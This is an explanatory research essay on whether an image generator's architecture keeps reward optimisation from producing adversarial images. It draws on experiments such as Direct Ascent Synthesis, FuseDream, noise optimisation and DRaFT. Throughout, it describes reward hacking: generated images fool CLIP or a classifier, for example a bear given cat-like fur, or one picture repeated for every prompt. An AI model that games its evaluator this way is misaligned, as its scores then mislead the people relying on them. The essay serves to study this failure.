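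Convolution can have a quite different effect without upsampling. In *The Neural Tangent Link Between CNN Denoisers and Non-Local Filters*, Tachella, Tang and Davies (2020) calculated JJᵀ for very wide convolutional networks with random noise as input. For a deep network without upsampling, ησ² is about 0.25 for a uniform image and 0.75/d for every other pattern, where d is the number of pixels. In a 256 by 256 greyscale image, σ² is about 22,000 times larger for the uniform image than for any other pattern. A gentle shadow across the picture and fine static have the same σ², so this network would damp both equally.

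### A smooth direction and a fine one

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a picture can change in only two directions, a smooth one with σ² = 1 and a fine one with σ² = 0.01, and the step size is 0.1. The score is quadratic with curvature 1 and peaks at distance 1 from the start in each direction, so the slope in each direction equals the remaining distance to the peak.

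At each step, the network covers a fraction ησ² of the remaining distance, which is 10% in the smooth direction and 0.1% in the fine one. After 30 steps it has covered 96% of the smooth distance (1 − 0.9³⁰) but only 3% of the fine distance (1 − 0.999³⁰). It needs about 3,160 steps to cover 96% of the fine distance. The pixel-level attacker covers 96% of both distances in 30 steps. The fraction of the distance remaining after τ steps follows the (1 − ησ²)^τ rule from the fitting experiments, because a quadratic score is equivalent to a squared distance from a target image.

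A higher learning rate cannot remove the gap. With a step size above 2, the network would overshoot the peak in the smooth direction by more at each step, and training would diverge. If σ = 0, the fine direction would not move at any step size.

### When the score has no peak nearby

If the score is linear, with a slope of 1 in both directions, the network moves 0.1 per step in the smooth direction and 0.001 in the fine one for as long as training continues.

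| Steps | Quadratic score: smooth | Quadratic score: fine | Linear score: smooth | Linear score: fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 300 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 30 | 0.3 |
| 3,160 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 316 | 3.16 |

With the quadratic score, the smooth movement stops while the fine movement catches up, so ending the run early gives a cleaner picture. With the linear score, the fine movement is 1% of the smooth movement at every step, so ending early shrinks both without changing their ratio. The network damps the fine direction a hundredfold compared with the pixel-level attacker, whether at step 30 or step 3,000.

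The argument for early stopping therefore depends partly on the shape of the evaluator's score. In fitting experiments, the score always peaks at the target picture, where the error is zero. A reward model's score may keep rising long after the pictures have stopped improving, and while it does, the linear case is probably the better guide.

A steep slope can also cancel the damping. The distance moved is proportional to σ² times the slope, so a fine direction whose σ² is 100 times smaller moves as far as the smooth one if its slope is 100 times steeper. The contribution to the score is proportional to σ² times the slope squared, so a slope only 10 times steeper is enough for the fine direction to supply half of the rise in the score. In that case it moves only a tenth as far as the smooth one, and a person may not notice the change. If both patterns are spread evenly over the image, then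 when the smooth change reaches 0.07 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the fine change is 0.007, the size of the change that made an image classifier label a panda as a gibbon.

Many weak slopes can together have the same effect as a single steep one. Suppose 1% of an image's patterns are smooth with σ² = 1, the rest are fine with σ² = 0.01, and the evaluator has the same slope along all of them. The fine patterns then supply 99% of the pixel-level attacker's gain and about half of the network's. Whether the damping protects an evaluator therefore depends on how the evaluator's gradient divides between smooth and fine patterns, which the generator's architecture does not determine.

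### One set of weights for every picture

So far the generator has produced only one picture. When many pictures share the weights, the formula for the picture made from z becomes

Δx(z) ≈ η · average over z′ of J(z)J(z′)ᵀg(z′)

where z′ runs over all the inputs in training. Franceschi, de Bézenac and colleagues (2021), in *A Neural Tangent Kernel Perspective of GANs*, derived this equation for generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN's evaluator, the discriminator, learns to tell generated pictures from real ones and keeps learning while the generator trains, but the equation for a single generator step is the same as with a fixed evaluator.

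The product J(z)J(z′)ᵀ is called the neural tangent kernel. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), it measures how similarly two examples respond to a tiny change in the weights. *Unifying GANs and Score-Based Diffusion as Generative Particle Models* (Franceschi, Gartrell and colleagues, 2023) describes the kernel as smoothing the evaluator's gradient across pictures, so that moving one picture also moves its neighbours. In the limiting case the paper identifies, the kernel is zero between different pictures and leaves each picture's own gradient unchanged, so every picture follows the evaluator's gradient independently. The generator then has no effect on the path, and each picture moves exactly as a pixel-level attacker would move it.

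Suppose there are 1,000 pictures and a fine pattern whose kernel is 1 between a picture and itself and 0.25 between any two different pictures. If adding the pattern raises every picture's score with slope 1, the contributions reinforce one another, and each picture moves by about 0.25η per step. If half the pictures need the pattern added and the other half need it subtracted, the contributions mostly cancel, and each picture moves only 0.00075η per step in the direction that raises its score. The tailored change is over 300 times slower than the shared one, and the gap widens with more pictures.

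A pixel-level attacker computes a new gradient for each picture. A trained generator receives only z and perhaps a prompt, so its weights must encode a function from these inputs to the right adversarial pattern if it is to add a different one to each picture. It doesn't need such a function to add a single pattern that works on every picture. A constant added in the last layer can shift the colour of every picture, and a few weights may be enough to put the same texture in every background.

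Research on spectral bias suggests that networks are especially slow to learn functions that vary quickly with z. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018) found that networks first learn low-frequency functions, which vary slowly with the input, and that high-frequency components are less robust to changes in the weights because many weights have to be finely tuned to work together. In a network that maps pixel coordinates to colours, high frequency means fine detail in the picture. An image generator's input is z, so high frequency means that the output changes sharply from one noise sample to the next. An adversarial pattern that needs a different form for every sample is a high-frequency function in this sense.

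Weight sharing therefore protects mainly against changes tailored to single pictures, and it protects less as the training set becomes less varied. If every prompt asks for a dog, a pattern that raises the score only on dogs is effectively shared by all the pictures. The deep image prior experiments use one picture and one z, so no weights are shared across pictures and the experiments provide no evidence about this protection.

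### The damping can weaken during training

The formula is accurate for a small step, but J depends on the weights and can change quickly as they change. For example, let the strength of a fine pattern be the product u·v of two weights, both starting at 0.1. σ² for this pattern is u² + v², which starts at 0.02. If the score is linear in the strength with slope 1 and the step size is 0.1, each step multiplies both weights by 1.1. After 24 steps, the strength has grown from 0.01 to 0.97 and σ² from 0.02 to 1.94. If σ² had stayed at 0.02, the strength would have reached only 0.058.

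In this example, repeated updates from the evaluator's gradient make the generator more sensitive to the pattern that raises the score. This qualifies the result for linear scores. If σ² grows for the fine pattern but not for the smooth one, the mix gets worse as training continues, so stopping earlier does help.

The example also shows that σ = 0 at the current weights does not prove a hard limit. If u and v are both zero, then σ is zero and gradient ascent on this score cannot start the pattern. But the pattern is still in the generator's range, and an update made for some other reason could make σ nonzero by moving one of the weights away from zero. In the generator that copies pixels into blocks, σ is zero for fine static at every setting of the weights, so no update can make it nonzero.

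In theory, J stays fixed if the network is extremely wide, because each weight then barely moves. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) explains that practical networks often operate far from this limit, and that their effective kernel then evolves toward the function they are learning. The size of this change varies between networks. The smooth patterns in Heckel and Soltanolkotabi's four-layer generator were stable, but that network was fitting a fixed signal. An evaluator whose gradient keeps pointing toward the same fine texture could change J differently.

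### Adam and other optimisers

The formula ηJJᵀg applies to plain gradient ascent, but most developers train with Adam, which divides each weight's step by a running measure of that weight's recent gradient sizes. Ignoring momentum, the picture then moves by ηJHJᵀg, where H is the diagonal matrix of these rescalings. Adam boosts the steps of weights with small gradients, and these weights may control fine patterns.

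The effect is clearest in sign descent, a simplified relative of Adam that moves every weight by the same amount, however large or small its gradient. In the two-direction example, suppose each direction has its own weight, with σ = 1 for the smooth direction and σ = 0.1 for the fine one. A step of size 0.1 moves the picture by 0.1 in the smooth direction and 0.01 in the fine one, so the network reaches the peak in 10 steps and 100 steps respectively. The gap shrinks from a hundredfold to tenfold because the network multiplies by σ once instead of twice. In a real network each weight affects many patterns at once, so the gap may not change in such a simple way.

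*Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace* (Sabanayagam and Lucey, 2026) analyses the same question in deep matrix factorization, where training adjusts several matrices until their product equals a target matrix. It calculates how long a component of the product takes to grow from a very small starting strength. By its formulas, with four matrices and a target strength of 1 for the component, lowering the starting strength from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ makes gradient descent take about a hundred times longer to reach half strength, but sign descent only about 12% longer.

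Under an approximation that ignores Adam's memory of past gradients, Sabanayagam and Lucey found that Adam acts like sign descent while gradients are large compared with a small constant in its denominator, and like gradient descent once they are small. This constant, usually seen as a safeguard against dividing by zero, therefore also affects how strongly training suppresses weak components. These results assume a linear model whose matrices start out aligned with the target, so they identify a mechanism but don't measure its strength in an image generator.

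Tachella and colleagues compared the two optimisers by running the deep image prior's denoising task on nine colour images and keeping the output closest to each clean image. An autoencoder, which shrinks its internal images and then enlarges them again, averaged 15.0 dB with gradient descent and 29.2 dB with Adam. The noisy images themselves score about 20.2 dB, so gradient descent did worse than no denoising at all. It kept J nearly fixed and acted as a crude low-pass filter. Adam changed the hidden layers enough to use similarities between distant parts of the target picture. Tachella and colleagues conclude that low-pass filtering, the explanation Heckel and Soltanolkotabi proposed, does not account for the deep image prior's performance.

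Adam still fitted the noise more slowly than the picture in this experiment, or no intermediate output would have come so close to the clean image. But it reached sharp edges that gradient descent did not, by adapting J to structure in the target. In policy training, the evaluator's gradient replaces the difference between output and target, so Adam would probably adapt J to whatever structure that gradient contains. A fine texture that recurs across the image would then be easier to reach than expected from its initial σ², while unstructured static might remain slow to reach.

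Other studies disagree about how much bias remains. *Momentum Diminishes the Effect of Spectral Bias in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2022) found that Adam converged faster than gradient descent with momentum in wide networks that solve differential equations, and suggested that Adam's rescaling may further reduce spectral bias. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) reports that stochastic gradient descent favours simple solutions, whereas Adam learns richer features and more nonlinear decision boundaries. But *Blockwise Stabilized Adaptive Cubic Regularization with Subsolvers via Recurrence* (2026) states that Adam and Muon, a newer optimiser, still show spectral bias, with high frequencies lagging by orders of magnitude. That paper proposes a competing optimiser to reduce the lag, and a larger lag would strengthen its case.

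These positions are compatible if Adam shortens the delay without removing it. None of the studies measured the delay for a pretrained image generator following a reward model's gradient, where both J and g would differ. Widening the generator would not necessarily bring Adam closer to the fixed-J theory, since Tachella and colleagues found that as they added channels, the total change in the hidden weights shrank under gradient descent but not under Adam.

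## Does changing what is optimised stop the evaluator from being fooled?

To test a parameterization, an experimenter can keep the evaluator fixed and change only which variables the optimiser adjusts. If optimising pixels produces static and optimising other variables produces a recognisable picture, the choice of variables caused the difference. Several groups have come close to this design, some with untrained parameterizations and some with trained generators whose weights stay frozen. Many of them also modified the score, which makes it harder to tell which change helped.

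### Matching a classifier's features

AlexNet, an early image classifier, turns a picture into a new list of numbers at each of its eight layers. Ulyanov and colleagues took the list Φ(x₀) that one layer computes from a photograph x₀, and searched for an image x with the same list by minimising

‖Φ(x) − Φ(x₀)‖²

Many images share the same list, so a direct search may end at an unnatural image. An earlier method discouraged this with a penalty on total variation, which measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. Ulyanov and colleagues dropped the penalty and optimised the weights of an untrained generator instead.

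The generator gave much clearer pictures than the penalty. The difference was largest at deep layers such as the sixth and seventh, where the penalty still left noisy images and the generator's images were often interpretable. A third method, a network trained to reverse AlexNet's features, tended to produce blurry averages. The comparison consists of example pictures and doesn't include a run that optimises pixels directly without a penalty.

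This is good evidence that an untrained generator can steer a search away from noise when another network supplies the gradient. But the task is easier than policy training because, as in the fitting experiments, the loss is zero at the original photograph, so a natural image is always among the best solutions. The search must also match thousands of numbers at once (4,096 at the sixth layer), whereas a reward model returns a single number and nothing guarantees that a natural image gets the highest reward.

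### An image as a sum of layers

In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) directly optimised the score from an evaluator called CLIP. OpenAI trained CLIP's two networks, one for pictures and one for text, to give matching pictures and captions similar lists of numbers. The score is the cosine similarity between the picture's list and the list for a prompt such as "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland".

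They did not optimise the pixels directly but wrote the image as a sum of layers of different sizes:

x = ½ + ½ · tanh( Σᵣ resize(Pᵣ) )

Each Pᵣ is a colour image of r by r pixels, where r runs from 1 to 224. Resizing enlarges it to 224 by 224, and tanh keeps the final pixel values between 0 and 1. Stochastic gradient descent updates all the layers together for 100 steps.

The largest layer has one entry for every pixel value, so it alone could produce any image whose values are strictly between 0 and 1. This method can therefore reach the same images as a pixel-level attacker, including static, and differs only in how it searches for them.

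In a simplified version, a greyscale picture of 256 by 256 pixels is built from nine layers, from 1 by 1 to 256 by 256. Each layer is twice as wide as the one before, and the smaller ones are enlarged to full size by copying pixels. For a uniform change in brightness, σ² is the sum of the block areas, 1 + 4 + 16 + … + 65,536, which is 87,381. For the finest patterns, whose values sum to zero within every 2 by 2 block, σ² is 1 because only the 256 by 256 layer contributes. If the evaluator had the same slope along every pattern, these finest patterns would supply 75% of the gain in score for an attacker who changes pixels directly, but only about 8% for one who changes the layers.

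For the pixel-level attacker, σ² is 1 for every pattern, so at the same step size the layers do not slow the static down. They add a much larger smooth change on top of it, and the static may still be strong enough to matter.

Fort and Whitaker compared three versions of their method on the same task:

- Moving plain pixels gave the noise-like patterns typical of adversarial attacks.
- Adding augmentations and averaging the gradients of three CLIP models gave an image with some structure but no coherence.
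- Adding the layers as well gave a natural-looking, interpretable picture.

An augmentation is a random change made to the image before the evaluator scores it. Here the program made 32 copies of the image at every step, randomly shifted each copy by up to 56 pixels in each direction, and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each pixel. Fort and Whitaker say averaging over three CLIP models improved the pictures only slightly, so the augmentations probably account for most of the change between the first two versions.

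The comparison lacks a fourth version, with the layers but without augmentation, though Fort and Whitaker say of the layers and the augmentations that "neither is sufficient alone". They report no scores for any version, so a reader cannot tell whether the natural-looking picture reached the same CLIP similarity as the static.

They also found that the power of the generated images falls with frequency f as 1/f², as it does in photographs. This is weak evidence of realism, because randomly shifting the sine waves that make up a photograph can make it unrecognisable without changing its power spectrum. A parameterization that favours low frequencies would also push the spectrum towards this pattern, whatever the image depicted.

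### How augmentation changes the evaluator

With augmentation, the optimiser raises the average score of many altered copies of an image. This average is a different function of the image, so it is in effect a different evaluator.

To see what the shifts do, suppose the score is a weighted sum of pixel values, and the weights include fine vertical stripes that alternate between plus and minus from one column to the next. An image with matching stripes scores well, but moving it sideways by one pixel flips the sign of the stripes' contribution. Shifts of up to 56 pixels either way give 113 horizontal positions, and all but one of the contributions cancel when they are added up. The average score therefore rewards the stripes only 1/113 as much as the original score does. A uniform tint scores the same at every position, so averaging doesn't reduce its score.

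The layers make smooth patterns easier for the optimiser to change, and the shifts reduce the reward for fine patterns. Either one alone biases the search toward smooth images, so when both are used, we cannot tell how much each contributed to a good image.

When the score is a weighted sum, the added noise has no effect on the average gradient, because random changes to the pixels cancel out. The noise matters only when the score is curved. Averaging over it then flattens peaks so narrow that a little noise moves the image off them, and many adversarial images may sit on such peaks.

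If real evaluators were weighted sums, averaging over shifts would also suppress useful structure, because a dog-shaped pattern of weights would reward a dog in only one position. CLIP can recognise a dog in many positions, so the evidence for "dog" survives the averaging, while patterns tied to particular pixels mostly cancel out. A developer could apply the same averaging to a reward model whatever policy network it scored, so the protection would come from the evaluator.

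### The same layers with different evaluators

Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) used the layered method in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* to study vision-language models, which process pictures and text together. They took Gemma 3 4B's internal representation of a word, such as "octopus", at one layer. They then adjusted a grey image over 600 steps to make its representation at that layer as similar as possible to the word's, applying random shifts and noise as Fort and Whitaker had.

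To check the results, they asked GPT-5, which took no part in the optimisation, what each image showed. When the question named the category, such as "which animal is this?", GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals from the first layer and about 70% of the seasons, but almost none of the famous people or nationalities. When the question didn't name the category, only animals gave reliable results, at about 45% for the first layer.

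Recognition by another model is a stricter test than a high score from the model under optimisation. However, Wybitul and colleagues say that people would struggle to identify many of the images GPT-5 named correctly. They did not run the search on plain pixels, so the recognition rates do not measure how much the layers helped.

The most relevant result for the protective claim comes from Wybitul and colleagues, who changed the evaluator but kept the parameterization, augmentations and optimisation settings the same. They used layers 10, 15 and 20 of Gemma. GPT-5 recognised about 40% of the animals made with layer 10 and almost none of those made with layers 15 and 20.

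A separate test suggests why. In roughly layers 15 to 22, the representations of the words "apple" and "orange" were more similar to those of white noise than to those of photographs, including photographs of the right fruit. If an evaluator scores noise above apples, raising the score does not push the optimiser towards drawing an apple, however smoothly it searches. In a second model, InternVL 3 8B, the words were not more similar to noise than to photographs, and animals made with its middle layers stayed recognisable.

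### Moving the code of a frozen generator

A trained generator restricts the image more than a sum of layers does. If its weights stay fixed and the optimiser changes only its input, every image comes from a network trained to produce realistic pictures. Programmers tried this soon after OpenAI released CLIP in 2021, using BigGAN, a GAN trained on photographs from 1,000 categories. BigGAN's input, or latent code, combines random noise with a description of the category.

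In *FuseDream*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2021) started from a BigGAN code that produced a dog and optimised it for the caption "A photo of a cat". The CLIP score rose, but the colours changed only slightly and the picture still showed a dog. BigGAN can draw cats, so it could have produced a better solution. The optimiser stayed near its starting point because it could raise the score there.

Liu and colleagues then replaced the CLIP score with its average over copies of the image with random changes in colour, position and size, and copies with a piece cut out. Starting from the same dog image, the optimiser quickly produced a white cat. The ordinary CLIP score rose by about as much as it had for the recoloured dog.

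This is the clearest comparison in the section because both runs use the same generator and starting picture. Freezing a realistic generator did not stop it from fooling CLIP, but changing the score did. However, the example is a single picture chosen to illustrate the problem.

Liu and colleagues also ran a larger test on 30,000 captions from COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. For each generated picture, a retrieval model had to pick the right caption out of 100. They ran the test with CLIP and with an older retrieval model that neither method had optimised:

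| Pictures | CLIP picks the right caption | Other model picks the right caption |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 82.8% | 68.6% |
| BigSleep | 91.9% | 28.8% |
| FuseDream | 98.5% | 66.1% |

BigSleep is an earlier program that also adjusts BigGAN's input to raise the CLIP score. CLIP gives its pictures higher scores for matching their captions than it gives real photographs, but the other model gives them much lower scores than real photographs. Reward hacking would produce this pattern, although the other model may also be less reliable on strange pictures.

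FuseDream's pictures score even higher with CLIP and nearly match real photographs on the other test. Augmentation cannot explain all of the improvement, because FuseDream also improves the search. It draws 10,000 random codes, keeps the few with the best averaged scores, and optimises a weighted combination of them. Even so, both programs used BigGAN, which did not by itself prevent the gap in BigSleep's results.

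### Moving the noise of a frozen diffusion model

Diffusion models, which have largely replaced GANs for image generation, take random noise as input. In *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024) froze the model and adjusted the noise used to generate each image to raise a reward. They optimised both the starting noise and the fresh noise that the sampler adds at each of 50 steps, because this was faster than optimising the starting noise alone.

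They found that freezing a model does not keep its outputs close to those it was trained to produce. In a toy example, they trained a small diffusion model to produce points on a ring with a radius between 0.8 and 1.2. The reward was highest at the point (1.4, 1.4), about 1.98 from the centre and well outside the ring. After 1,000 gradient steps, every sample had left the ring.

In a second example, the image model Stable Diffusion v1.5 drew a black duck, and Tang and colleagues rewarded the image's average brightness. After 50 steps the duck was white. The two examples show that the optimiser can take a frozen generator to outputs it would almost never produce from random noise, or that contradict its prompt. Neither shows a learned evaluator making a mistake, because brightness and the toy reward are fixed formulas.

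Stable Diffusion v1.5 decodes each 512 by 512 picture from 16,384 numbers, about 2% of the number of pixel values. It can therefore produce only a very small fraction of the pictures that an attacker who edits pixels directly can, but those pictures still included a wrong answer that scored well.

Tang and colleagues traced the problem to unusual noise. The model learned from Gaussian noise, and its errors may be large for inputs that Gaussian sampling almost never produces, such as all zeros. They added a penalty that divides the noise into pairs of numbers and checks whether the pairs have the mean and covariance expected of Gaussian noise. It repeats the check after randomly shuffling the numbers, which makes unusual arrangements easier to detect. At similar brightness, pictures optimised with the penalty matched their prompts better than those optimised without it.

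The penalty had a smaller effect with learned evaluators. Tang and colleagues tried three models trained on human ratings or preferences, optimising one and using the other two as checks. When they optimised the Aesthetic Score, the two check scores fell without the penalty but not with it, and the Aesthetic Score rose about as fast either way. They also distinguish this problem from one they did not study, in which a picture exploits a shortcut in the reward while looking much like an ordinary sample. A test for unusual noise might not catch such a picture.

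#### Does plausible noise give a plausible picture?

*MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) argues that controlling the noise is not enough. Its first proposition states that the model can turn two nearby noise vectors into very different distributions of images. In one example, the prompt asked for a fly, and direct noise optimisation produced a picture with a high Aesthetic Score but no fly.

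The proposition does not quite cover the penalty used by Tang and colleagues, which measures whether the noise looks random, not whether it stays close to where it started. But a simple calculation supports the same conclusion. Suppose an evaluator rewards movement in one direction, and the optimiser moves the 16,384 starting numbers five standard deviations that way. A random draw would land that far in that direction about once in 3.5 million attempts. Yet the squared length of the noise vector rises by only about 25, whereas it typically varies by about 181 between random draws. The averages and covariances of pairs would usually change little too. Noise can therefore pass a general test of randomness even when an optimiser has selected it for a very rare result.

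MIRA keeps the same variables and changes the objective. It subtracts a penalty for moving the distribution of images away from the one that the original noise would give:

maximise r(x) − β · KL( images from the optimised noise ‖ images from the original noise )

The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. Calculating the exact KL divergence would take too much computation, so Zhai and colleagues approximate an upper bound on it using quantities the diffusion model already calculates while removing noise.

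Measured by CMMD, a distance between sets of images, the results of direct noise optimisation were 0.281 from a set of 900 ordinary Stable Diffusion v1.5 pictures, and MIRA's were 0.063. In a study with 100 participants, people preferred MIRA's pictures in 80.3% of comparisons, although their average Aesthetic Score was lower. The preference was much weaker, at 55.75%, in a second study with a larger model, a different reward and different prompts.

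Both methods adjust the noise of a frozen generator, so the parameterization cannot explain the difference between them. The improvement depends on β, since reward hacking returns when β is too small and the reward hardly rises when it is too large.

When the reward was the Aesthetic Score, MIRA won only 53% of comparisons against a method that uses no optimisation and, in the same computing time, draws 50 ordinary pictures and keeps the highest-scoring one. MIRA won 80% when the reward was darkness, which ordinary samples rarely satisfy. Choosing from 50 pictures applies fewer than six bits of selection pressure, and every candidate comes from the model's usual distribution.

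#### Searching only the smooth part of the noise

In *Spectral Evolution Search*, Ye, Duan and colleagues (2026) restrict the variables more tightly. They first added small disturbances of equal size but different frequency to an image model's starting noise. Low-frequency disturbances rearranged the picture, while high-frequency ones barely changed it. Averaged over 100 prompts for the model SDXL, the effect fell steadily as frequency rose across eight bands, roughly following a power law.

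Their explanation is that the model learns to separate images from noise. It keeps low-frequency patterns in its noisy input, which are likely to belong to the picture, and removes high-frequency ones, which are more likely to be noise. A trained diffusion model thus weakens high-frequency patterns in its input, much as an untrained convolutional generator is slow to fit them in its target.

Ye and colleagues use this result to shrink the search by freezing the high-frequency part of the noise. With two levels of separation, this leaves a sixteenth of the variables to search. Their program uses no gradients. It samples a batch of candidates, keeps those with the highest rewards, and draws the next batch from a distribution fitted to them.

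They say that this prevents the reward hacking of gradient methods such as direct noise optimisation, which they say exploit fine artefacts that people cannot see. The picture's low sensitivity to high-frequency noise makes such an attack slower but does not rule it out. The measurements used disturbances of length 1, whereas the starting noise for a standard SDXL picture has a typical length of about 256. A gradient method can make changes much larger than 1 over many steps, and a steep slope in the evaluator's score can compensate for the noise's weak effect on the picture.

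Removing gradients also weakens the search, so good pictures from this method do not show that the frequency limit alone was responsible. The limit would not exclude the white duck either, because a change in overall brightness is about as low-frequency as a change can be.

### How much credit does the parameterization deserve?

The results are easier to compare when the variables and the score vary separately:

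| Variables | Original score | Score averaged over augmentations |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Noise-like adversarial patterns | Some structure, no coherence |
| Sum of layers | "Not sufficient", according to Fort and Whitaker | Recognisable pictures |
| Code of a frozen GAN | A dog with a high score for "cat" | A white cat |
| Noise of a frozen diffusion model | A high Aesthetic Score and no fly | No result |

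With the original score, none of the alternatives to pixels reliably stopped the evaluator from being fooled. With the averaged score, the sum of layers and the frozen GAN produced recognisable pictures, while pixels did not. The parameterization therefore seems to help, but only with a more robust evaluator. The main exception is the AlexNet inversions, where the untrained generator helped without any reported change to the loss, but a natural image was guaranteed to be among the best solutions.

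Most of this evidence is a few selected pictures, and the table combines experiments with different prompts, models and numbers of steps. A better test would run every combination on the same prompts and report both the score under optimisation and an independent judge's verdict. The missing version of Direct Ascent Synthesis, with layers but no augmentation, would be especially useful because it can produce every image the pixel-level attacker can.

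The left-hand column is the relevant one for a developer unless the training procedure averages the reward over augmentations. The frozen generators in that column produce realistic images because they were trained on photographs, so even if they had kept the evaluator from being fooled, that would not have shown that architecture alone protects an evaluator.

Some failures persist even with a smoother search and a more robust score. When Fort and Whitaker optimised images against CLIP, the results could spell out the subject in letters instead of depicting it. After noticing this in the images, they had to change the objective, giving "Optical Character Recognition" a negative weight in their prompts to suppress the text. Wybitul and colleagues also found written words in many of their images. In both studies, the text satisfied the evaluator without depicting the subject. A word stays legible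 when the image moves by 56 pixels, and large letters can survive added noise.

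## What do generators produce when their weights are trained against an evaluator?

The generators in the previous experiments kept their original weights, so the evaluator could influence only their inputs. Developers who use a reward model usually train the weights as well. Clark and colleagues did this with a method called Direct Reward Fine-Tuning (DRaFT). In one experiment, they gave the image model a high reward when a classifier mislabeled its pictures, which is close to a direct test of the protective claim.

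### How DRaFT changes the weights

DRaFT fine-tunes Stable Diffusion 1.4, which removes noise from a compressed version of a picture in 50 steps and then decodes the result into pixels. The reward's gradient passes back through the decoder and the denoising steps into LoRA matrices in the denoising network, which uses the same weights at every step. With these matrices, a layer that used to compute W₀x now computes

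W₀x + BAx

where the product BA has a rank of at most 8 in the smaller experiments and 32 in the larger ones.

When Clark and colleagues backpropagated through all 50 denoising steps, the gradient tended to explode. They got the best reward for a given amount of computation by backpropagating through only the last step. The picture is almost finished by then, but this training can still change more than its finest details because the trained matrices are applied at every step during generation. The matrices had to be active for at least 10 to 20 steps to change the pictures substantially.

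This shortcut also alters the formula for a training step. If J₁ contains only the derivatives that pass through the last denoising step, the picture changes by

Δx ≈ ηJJ₁ᵀg

instead of ηJJᵀg. With the full formula, a small enough step never lowers the score. With the shortcut it can, and the network no longer multiplies each pattern by exactly σ². The difference is large, since the one-step gradient was nearly at right angles to the gradient through more than 30 steps. The scores still rose quickly in practice.

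The decoder sets a firmer limit because DRaFT does not train it. The decoder produces the 786,432 values of a 512 by 512 picture from 16,384 numbers, so the small changes it can make to any one picture span at most 1/48 of the picture's dimensions. If the evaluator's gradient were unrelated to those dimensions, about 1/48 of its squared length would lie within them. The best available change would then raise the score about 14% (1/√48) as much as a pixel-level attacker's change of the same overall size. As with the generator that copies pixels into blocks, a larger change would make up the difference, and here it would have to be about seven times as large.

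### A bear with a cat's fur

In the adversarial experiment, each prompt named a bear, a dog or a mouse, and the reward increased with the probability a classifier gave to the label "cat". The classifier was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

After fine-tuning, the animals had cat-like textures but mostly kept their shapes. Clark and colleagues conclude that the classifier is biased towards texture, which earlier research had also found in networks trained on ImageNet.

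Stable Diffusion can draw cats, and a picture of one would have scored well without fooling the classifier, but training produced the fur instead. Similarly, programmers optimised BigGAN's input for the caption "A photo of a cat" and got a recoloured dog. In both cases the generator could have produced a correct picture, but the optimiser reached an adversarial one sooner.

The pathwise gradient suggests a reason. Stable Diffusion has already learned to draw fur, so its weights probably strongly influence fur patterns. Turning a bear's outline into a cat's requires changing the ears, muzzle and body together, and the required pixel changes depend on the animal's pose. Fur can change in roughly the same way in every picture, which is easier to achieve with weights that all the pictures share.

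The pictures support the reach premise because they showed fur rather than static. They count against the harmlessness premise because they still showed bears, but with a cat's fur. However, Clark and colleagues present only a few example pictures and no success rate, so we don't know how often the classifier labeled the pictures "cat".

The experiment also did not include a frequency analysis of the pictures. The fine-tuned model could have added a perturbation beneath the visible fur as faint as the one that made a classifier label a panda a "gibbon", and a reader would not see it. Blurring the pictures slightly and classifying them again would test for this. If the classifier still labelled them "cat", the visible texture would probably be responsible. The experiment also lacks a pixel-level attack on the same classifier from the same starting pictures, which would show how much less an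 attacker gains by working through the generator.

Some evaluators gave better results. Clark and colleagues used an object detector as the reward. With the prompt "a bowl of fruit" and the query "strawberry", the model drew bowls with more and more strawberries. When they rewarded the absence of people from pictures of a farmers' market, the model stopped drawing people. A pixel-level attacker could probably have changed the detector's output without changing what the picture showed, so these examples are evidence for the protective claim.

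But a bowl of fruit is already close to a bowl of strawberries, whereas a bear is far from a cat. The generator may keep adversarial pictures from reaching its evaluator only when a correct picture is easier to produce. Which is easier would depend on the prompt and the evaluator as much as on the architecture.

### Fine detail on request

The fur leaves open whether the model could have produced finer patterns. Clark and colleagues provide some evidence on this with a reward for pictures that JPEG compresses badly. Let d(c(x)) be the picture x after compression and decompression. The reward is the squared error that compression introduces:

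r(x) = ‖x − d(c(x))‖²

Rewarding pictures that compress poorly as JPEGs favours fine detail, because JPEG saves space mainly by storing fine detail less accurately. The model fine-tuned on this reward drew complex, high-frequency foregrounds and backgrounds. With further training, the pictures had strong high-frequency texture and began to lose their meaning, and one octopus had more than eight arms. Rewarding pictures that compress well produced plain backgrounds and smooth foregrounds.

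The same kind of model, with the same frozen decoder, can therefore produce a lot of fine detail. This rules out the simplest version of the reach premise, that the architecture prevents high frequencies from appearing in the pictures.

It does not show that the model can produce an adversarial perturbation. Any fine detail increases the JPEG error, whereas an adversarial perturbation has to match the signs of the evaluator's gradient. The JPEG reward also has an unusual shape. Suppose compression removes certain fine patterns completely and leaves everything else unchanged. The reward is then the sum of the squared strengths of those patterns. A pattern of strength a has slope 2a, and a smooth pattern has slope zero. Under plain gradient ascent, each step multiplies the strength of a fine pattern by

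1 + 2ησ²

With η = 0.1 and σ² = 0.01, each step multiplies the pattern's strength by 1.002. Over 2,000 steps, the length of the smaller DRaFT runs, the pattern becomes about 54 times stronger. Even a heavily damped pattern can grow large, because its slope increases with its strength and no smooth pattern competes with it. A pattern that starts at zero stays there, so this reward mainly amplifies detail that the model already draws.

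The score from a classifier or reward model usually changes with both smooth and fine patterns. The JPEG experiment tests the case where it changes only with fine ones. The cat experiment suggests that when it changes with both, the generator produces visible texture first, but without a frequency analysis we can't tell how much fine noise came with the texture.

### Many prompts, one picture

Clark and colleagues also trained a model against the LAION aesthetic predictor, a small network that uses CLIP features to rate the beauty of pictures from 1 to 10. The prompts were the names of 45 common animals. The pictures improved at first, but eventually the model produced nearly the same high-scoring picture every time.

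The simplest way for a generator to raise its average score to that of its best single picture is to produce that picture for every prompt. The aesthetic predictor scores pictures without reference to the prompt, so ignoring the prompt does not lower the score. Sharing weights between pictures makes it harder to give each one its own adversarial pattern, but here it may have helped the optimiser by spreading one successful picture to all the prompts.

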